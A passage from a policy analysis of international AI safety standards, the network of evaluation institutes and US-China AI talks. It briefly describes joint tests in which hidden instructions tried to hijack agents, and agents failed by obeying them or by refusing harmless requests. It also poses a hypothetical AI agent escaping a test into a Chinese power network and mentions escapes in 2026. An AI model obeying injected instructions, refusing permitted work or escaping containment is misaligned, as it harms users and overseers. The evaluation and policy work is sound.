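The Consensus could reach Chinese standards through Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's new working group on AI and sits on the Consensus steering committee. But no American or Chinese standard is known to have taken wording from either edition. TC260's annex on agents, published two months after the 2026 Consensus, covers some of the same topics, but TC260 could also have drawn on its own earlier report on agents.

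Singapore's proposal for Part 8 of SC 42's testing series is better evidence of influence. The proposal, reproduced in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, describes current methods for testing text generators as fragmented and reports that developers want a common approach. It cites a Japanese guide to red teaming and two joint tests by the network of AI safety institutes as models to follow. Singapore has therefore brought testing practices from that network, to which China doesn't belong, into a committee where China votes.

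Singapore's proposal sets no numerical requirements, such as a minimum number of test questions, while China's GB/T 45654 requires a bank of at least 2,000. A Chinese company with such a bank and an American company with a small red team could probably both follow a standard written like Singapore's proposal. That makes it easier for rivals to accept, but it also allows very different amounts of testing.

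By mid-2026 ISO/IEC had listed Part 8 as a newly registered project with a working draft, so members can still change it. Industry demand explains the project at least as well as rivalry does. Singapore also has a commercial interest. It plans to certify private companies that test AI (GovInsider, *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*, 2026), and those companies would benefit from a recognised method.

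Singapore also used its position as host of SC 42's April plenary to organise training with ANSI for its Southeast Asian neighbours, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a statement from two government agencies. Such training could help small delegations that now often abstain.

### Britain and the institute network

Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence, after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023. Song and colleagues count 33 governments behind the 2025 edition, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues mention 29 national governments a year later, though they may be counting different kinds of members. The Singapore Consensus, which is an international research agenda and not a standard, borrows the report's definition of general-purpose AI and its principle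 of using several layers of protection.

Britain also coordinates the network of AI safety institutes, which began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traces the network to a statement from the Seoul summit that May. China was not among the countries behind it, which may be the simplest reason it isn't a member.

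The American government has since given the network a role in the rivalry. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Beijing is unlikely to trust a forum whose largest member gives that reason for taking part. The network can still broker agreements among the United States, the EU and their partners.

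In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name after a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The Americans hosted the meeting and had removed the word from their own institute's name six months earlier, so their preferences probably mattered. American party politics would explain those preferences at least as well as competition with China. The network's original mission statement referred to advancing AI safety, but the network now emphasises the science of evaluation.

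### The joint tests

The network has run three joint tests. The first took place in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, checked the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, according to the test's report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). The third covered AI agents. Neither China nor the United States is listed as a participant in the second or third test.

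*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third test. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, for which the participants prepared 158 tasks, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. In some tasks, the testers tried to hijack the agent with hidden instructions, as CAISI had done with DeepSeek's models. An agent failed if it obeyed those instructions or if it refused the user's harmless request. Two other AI models judged what the agents did, and people then checked the results in each language.

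These exercises changed how the members test. The second exercise used a single AI judge, so the participants added another in the third for comparison. They also translated the instructions for the agents and judges to see how that affected the results. Seah and colleagues were more interested in these questions of method than in ranking the models.

Running a test that others trust is harder. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies the second exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenya's institute checked answers in Swahili and wrote the analysis, but it didn't choose the models or define the measures, and there is no record that it had a right to repeat the test. Singapore ran the tests on its own software. Kenya did more in the third exercise, writing ten fraud tasks, while France and South Korea ran their own variations. If a member of the network can't repeat a result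 independently, a government outside it has even less reason to accept that result.

The network's first guidance document, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), followed in July 2026. It advises outside evaluators on automated tests, in which software or another model grades the answers. It recommends checking a sample of those grades against human judgements and scoring every model by the same criteria. It allows evaluators to give different models different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another can do.

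The guidance leaves out the methods that matter most for weapons risks and loss of control: red teaming, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps its users, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. No stronger draft is known and the network may cover these methods later, so the omissions don't show that the guidance was weakened. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as the next priority.

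Members also disagree about how to connect test results to real harm. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed on eight principles in early 2026, including clear objectives and honest reporting of uncertainty. They left open whether evaluators should use "risk models", which explain how the ability a test measures could lead to harm. The same gap appears in frontier developers' safety frameworks.

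Much of the guidance's content came from American work. It builds on a NIST draft on automated testing, and NIST noted that the members' early consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. The guidance also cites the requirement for valid and reproducible tests in the EU's Code of Practice. Following the guidance could therefore help evaluators produce results that are useful in both the United States and Europe. This is the clearest case of a broker's forum reducing fragmentation, though between allies and not between the United States and China.

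### South Korea

On 2 and 3 December 2025, South Korea hosted a summit at which ISO, IEC and ITU issued a joint Seoul Statement on AI standards. ISO expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries (*International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit*, 2025). ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025) lists four commitments, including taking more account of AI's social setting when writing standards and studying how standards and human rights affect each other. These commitments could influence future drafting, but they don't give developers anything to test or committees specific wording to adopt.

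There has been little known follow-up. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) records that the head of ITU's standards bureau reported the result to an advisory group in Geneva in January 2026. No committee is known to have changed a safety requirement because of the statement.

South Korea has had more effect as a drafter. Its Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) led the work on Part 2 of SC 42's testing series, which it calls the first key international AI testing standard under Korean leadership. ETRI is also leading Part 7, on red teaming, according to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*. With Singapore leading Part 8, middle powers (countries with some international influence but far less than the United States or China) are in charge of much of the series.

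Part 2 is already a published specification, so it has passed a vote in a committee that includes both rivals. Its passage doesn't prove both voted for it, since neither could have blocked it alone. South Korea is also not a purely neutral drafter. Asia Business Daily links the projects to the government's plans for "sovereign AI" and a place among the world's top three AI powers.

### Japan

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, during its presidency of the G7, a group of rich democracies. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, added a form for companies to report how they follow the code. The first 19 reports came from "a diverse group" of organisations, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*.

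Under OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, companies must complete a reporting form every year and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. A published report is not a certificate or an endorsement, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The form makes company practices easier to compare but does not require companies to pass a test.

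The second version came out in May 2026, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use them. OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that promised to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Google and Anthropic, which had pledged to report in the first round, were not on the list at launch, nor were any major Chinese developers. Google and Anthropic could still join, since companies can report at any time.

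The OECD said it simplified the new form to make reporting manageable for small firms, although the change could look like dilution. The Hiroshima process has changed what some companies disclose, but it has had no known effect on how they test models or on the wording of any ISO/IEC standard. It also can't broker between Washington and Beijing while China is outside the G7.

### Why middle powers might succeed

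A middle power can be easier to trust because it isn't trying to win the AI race. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a roughly $10 million call for research proposals, suggests that such countries could evaluate models independently and verify agreements between the great powers. But the foundation also wants more democratic countries to shape AI, and Beijing might not see a verifier with that aim as neutral.

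Some middle powers also have the expertise. Britain's institute is much better funded than CAISI, and Singapore and Britain wrote much of the software behind the joint tests. They can use this expertise without being leading AI developers, as long as companies give them access to models.

The four countries have at most four votes in SC 42, far too few to block a standard if every member votes, so they need allies. So far they have had more influence by writing drafts that others amend than by voting. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that, in technology generally, no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but middle powers together can keep some freedom of choice.

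### Why they might fail

The brokers' main weakness is their dependence on the great powers. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. A country that relies on American protection or Chinese trade may hesitate to publish a test result that embarrasses either power.

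Access to models is a more immediate problem. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to withdraw Anthropic's Mythos model entirely, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. A foreign institute can examine a closed American model only if the developer agrees and the US government doesn't object. Open-weight models are easier to obtain, and the second joint test used two of them, but the most capable systems are not among them.

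Canada's experience that month shows how hard independence is. *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race* (Djuric, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney released a strategy to reduce reliance on American technology companies and made a bid to lead the middle powers. Less than two weeks later, at the G7 summit in France, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition on AI risks, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes a speaker at a Canadian event who wanted a middle-power coalition because Canada didn't yet have "the right chips" to make demands alone.

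In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to promote cooperation among middle powers. In December, Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) proposed that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against loss of control of AI. The G20 is a more promising place for brokerage than the G7 or the institute network because its members include China as well as the United States and the EU. But Krasodomski acknowledges that the plan depends on both Washington and Beijing, so Britain could set the agenda and still fail to secure an agreement.

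## Committees and talks as channels for contact between Washington and Beijing

Britain's G20 plan depends on whether Washington and Beijing will talk to each other about AI risks. The two governments held no dedicated AI talks between May 2024 and September 2026, but engineers from both countries kept meeting in SC 42.

### Who meets in SC 42

SC 42 usually holds two plenaries a year, and its working groups meet in between, often online. Many of the American and Chinese experts who attend are company employees.

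Every SC 42 project, including the Chinese-led TS 8200, belongs to the whole committee, so Americans and Chinese meet there as part of a larger group and have no project of their own. Outsiders can't tell how often an American and a Chinese engineer work on the same clause.

Export rules were a serious obstacle until the 2024 exemption removed most of the legal doubt about ordinary standards work. Visa refusals probably do less damage than they once did because many experts attend remotely, though there is no known public count of refusals. Budget cuts affect government experts more than company experts. After the departures from CAISI, SC 42 is more likely to be short of American officials who test models than of American engineers.

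### Five government meetings

| Meeting | Who led | Result on AI | Testing methods or standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Officials, with diplomats on the Chinese side | An exchange of views on risks and governance | No known result |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | Agreement to start government talks | The US Treasury secretary spoke of "best practices" |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng | First talks; an American proposal for incident alerts | None reported |
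| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi | A dialogue and an incident channel | Neither government's description of the dialogue mentions them |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | "Minimum guardrails"; human involvement in military decisions | Bessent expected an exchange on testing; no result announced |

The Geneva meeting followed from a summit between Xi and President Biden in San Francisco. In November 2024 the two presidents also agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a planned second round of AI talks never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office.

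The two governments described the Beijing summit very differently. China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry but doesn't mention AI. Bessent said in interviews that the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, an aim both could accept because it constrained neither government. But he also said the United States would put American values into AI models and "roll those out to the world", which Beijing is unlikely to accept as a basis for common rules. Specialists interviewed for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain how much the new channels would achieve.

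Bessent took the lead partly because the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had moved to an advisory role in March, and partly because the trade teams were already in contact. Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI during a round of trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI.

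Holding AI talks as part of trade talks has two drawbacks. The officials named in these accounts are responsible for tariffs and investment, and none comes from CAISI or TC260, which know more about testing. Combining the talks also puts AI safety on the same agenda as the dispute over chip exports, so one side could hold up progress on safety to win concessions on chips.

Relations were tense when the talks began. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. Distilling means training a model on another model's output. China called the accusation groundless. Some Chinese commentators suspected that Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand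 (Asia Times, 2026).

At the Washington summit, the two governments used different names for their AI dialogue. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" seventh. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term. The two texts match closely on substance. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a further exchange in or by November, and a channel for incidents.

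American officials also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it must not "drift toward global governance". According to Roytburg, Trump wrote on the morning of his meeting with Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

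### What "minimum guardrails" meant

In a speech on 10 November, ahead of the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come in public to putting the content of safety standards on the agenda.

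After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition" (quoted in BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The phrase therefore contained no requirement that developers could test or standards committees could write down.

The next day, Bessent described a more definite result, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not take major military action on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it doesn't affect how companies test civilian models.

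Trade was easier to discuss. George Chen, a consultant interviewed in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thought both governments might prefer to start with farm goods, where they could show results and build trust. Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

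It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue on AI took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that the governments had announced no separate date, and no later announcement is known. The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the dialogue. China did announce comparable meetings that month. Its defence ministry gave the date and place of a military crisis-communication meeting, held in Washington on 2 and 3 November (Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026)), and its commerce ministry announced a video meeting on trade on 13 November. The lack of a similar notice about AI suggests that no full session took place, though officials could have met privately.

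### The incident channel

The two governments have agreed to create an incident channel, but there is no public evidence that it works yet. EconoTimes found no information on who would staff it, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced a discussion on 23 November about how the governments were moving forward with the channel and the dialogue.

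Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese power company's network. The Chinese defenders see an intrusion from the United States and can't tell whether it is an accident or an attack. A quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation if someone in Beijing answers and believes the explanation. A spy agency caught in the network could also call and claim an accident, so the Americans would probably have to supply evidence.

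Earlier crisis lines give reason for doubt. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to send an alert and how to respond, so one could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

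Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that a notification system doesn't require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. He would like designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the mechanism is achievable but points out that the private sector isn't involved. This is a serious gap because a company will usually discover an escape before its government does, and may not have to report it.

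If Washington and Beijing both used SC 42's draft standard on incident reports, ISO/IEC 25870, their officials could compare reports in a common form without first arguing over terms. Neither government is known to have proposed this, and the standard isn't due until late 2027.

### Unofficial dialogues and China's safety association

American and Chinese scientists have kept up more contact than their governments have. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

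Experts also meet in "track II" dialogues, where participants don't speak for their governments. One series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together Western and Chinese scientists and publishes consensus statements. At its Venice meeting, participants recommended research on ways to verify claims about AI systems. Such groups can't commit a government or a company to anything, but they can discuss a subject before officials are ready to negotiate. Some of their members, like contributors to the Singapore Consensus, also work on standards.

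Xinhua's list of summit results includes no role for the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes and seemingly the obvious partner for CAISI. If Beijing now prefers to work through its own World AI Cooperation Organization, American testers may have no clear Chinese institution to contact.

### What rivals can safely share

Governments may fear that work on safety will help a rival build more powerful AI. Bucknall and colleagues divide this fear into four risks:

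1. The joint work makes AI more capable everywhere.
2. It helps the rival more than it helps the country sharing its knowledge.
3. It reveals other national secrets, such as weak points in a power grid.
4. It gives the rival an opportunity for sabotage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Rival powers have shared safety technology before, despite these risks. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The locks made an accidental war less likely, and American experts could explain them without revealing how the weapons worked.

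The paper compares four areas of AI safety. The authors judge that rivals can work together more easily on verification methods and shared protocols, which include standards, than on shared computing infrastructure or model evaluations. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. The authors warn that states and companies often use standards work to advance their own interests, but regard Chinese misuse of the process as the exception.

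The table below applies the four risks to vocabulary, evaluation methods and incident reports, extending the paper's reasoning to cases the paper doesn't discuss directly.

| Risk | Vocabulary | Evaluation methods | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable AI everywhere | Very low | Low, though developers may train models to beat a published test | Low, unless a report explains a new technique |
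| Greater help to the rival | Very low | High for methods that draw out a model's hidden abilities | Low for a common form, higher for technical details |
| Exposure of secrets | Very low | High for weapons and cyber tests, low for bias tests | High if a report reveals an unrepaired flaw |
| Opportunity for harm | A country may push for wording that favours it | Joint tests may give a rival access to models and test systems | A country may send a false alert |

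Vocabulary is the safest of the three, and SC 42 has already produced a terminology standard that China and the EU both use. But if an "incident" were defined as requiring physical injury, a country could choose not to report an agent that stole data. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a common definition could help countries connect their domestic reporting systems.

Whether rivals can safely share an evaluation method depends on its subject. Testers often use special prompts to measure the limits of a model's abilities, and the same prompts can improve the model. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, raised scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Rivals can more safely share advice on checking automated grades or reporting uncertainty. SC 42's drafts on testing methods are closer to this kind of advice than to a detailed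 weapons test.

Bessent's planned exchange on testing could have covered either kind of material. A company engineer who brought unpublished methods to a private government meeting probably couldn't rely on the export exemption for published standards.

Sharing a definition of an incident and a reporting form is safer than sharing the reports' contents. A recipient who learns that an agent escaped through a particular server flaw also learns where to attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggested starting with limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details. In the power company example, Washington could say when the agent escaped, which systems it reached and how to stop it, without describing the model.

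The analysis doesn't weigh the benefits of cooperation in each area. All 22 authors worked at Western institutions, and Chinese officials may have different views on what is sensitive. The analysis also predates the breakouts of 2026, which gave both countries a stronger reason to share warnings.

### Dull committees and frontier risk

One argument for SC 42 is that it survives political crises because its work is technical and dull. Presidents don't have to defend votes on matters such as the definition of a neural network, and the committee's meetings don't depend on two leaders getting along or on the outcome of a trade dispute. SC 42 kept growing and taking on new projects while the government dialogue was suspended.

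The Huawei dispute kept American engineers from speaking in telecom committees whose work was just as technical, so technical subject matter alone does not protect a committee from political conflict. SC 42 may also have avoided such conflict because nobody has brought it the most contentious subjects. A detailed test for biological weapons would attract far more attention from security officials than a glossary does.

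The opposing view is that SC 42 lacks the people and authority to deal with frontier risk. The AI safety institutes have no formal role there, and SC 42 can't order a company to report an incident. A standard that takes three years to develop is too slow a response to a cyberattack. The government channel has more authority, since presidents can direct their officials to share a warning or stop a military response. But so far it has no public procedures, and the people named in its talks are mostly trade negotiators.

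The second view is more convincing on emergencies and dangerous-capability tests. SC 42 is the better channel for definitions, report forms and general test methods, because these need patience and broad agreement more than political authority. Neither channel is known to have changed a frontier-safety requirement, so this contact provides no evidence that rivalry has sped up, weakened or split a standard.

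Rivalry helps explain why the talks have produced so little. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Trump's opposition to AI regulation at home is another explanation, and would limit what American negotiators could offer any country. The two governments could still improve technical contact without a new agreement by adding model testers from CAISI and from TC260's member organisations to the delegations they already send to SC 42.
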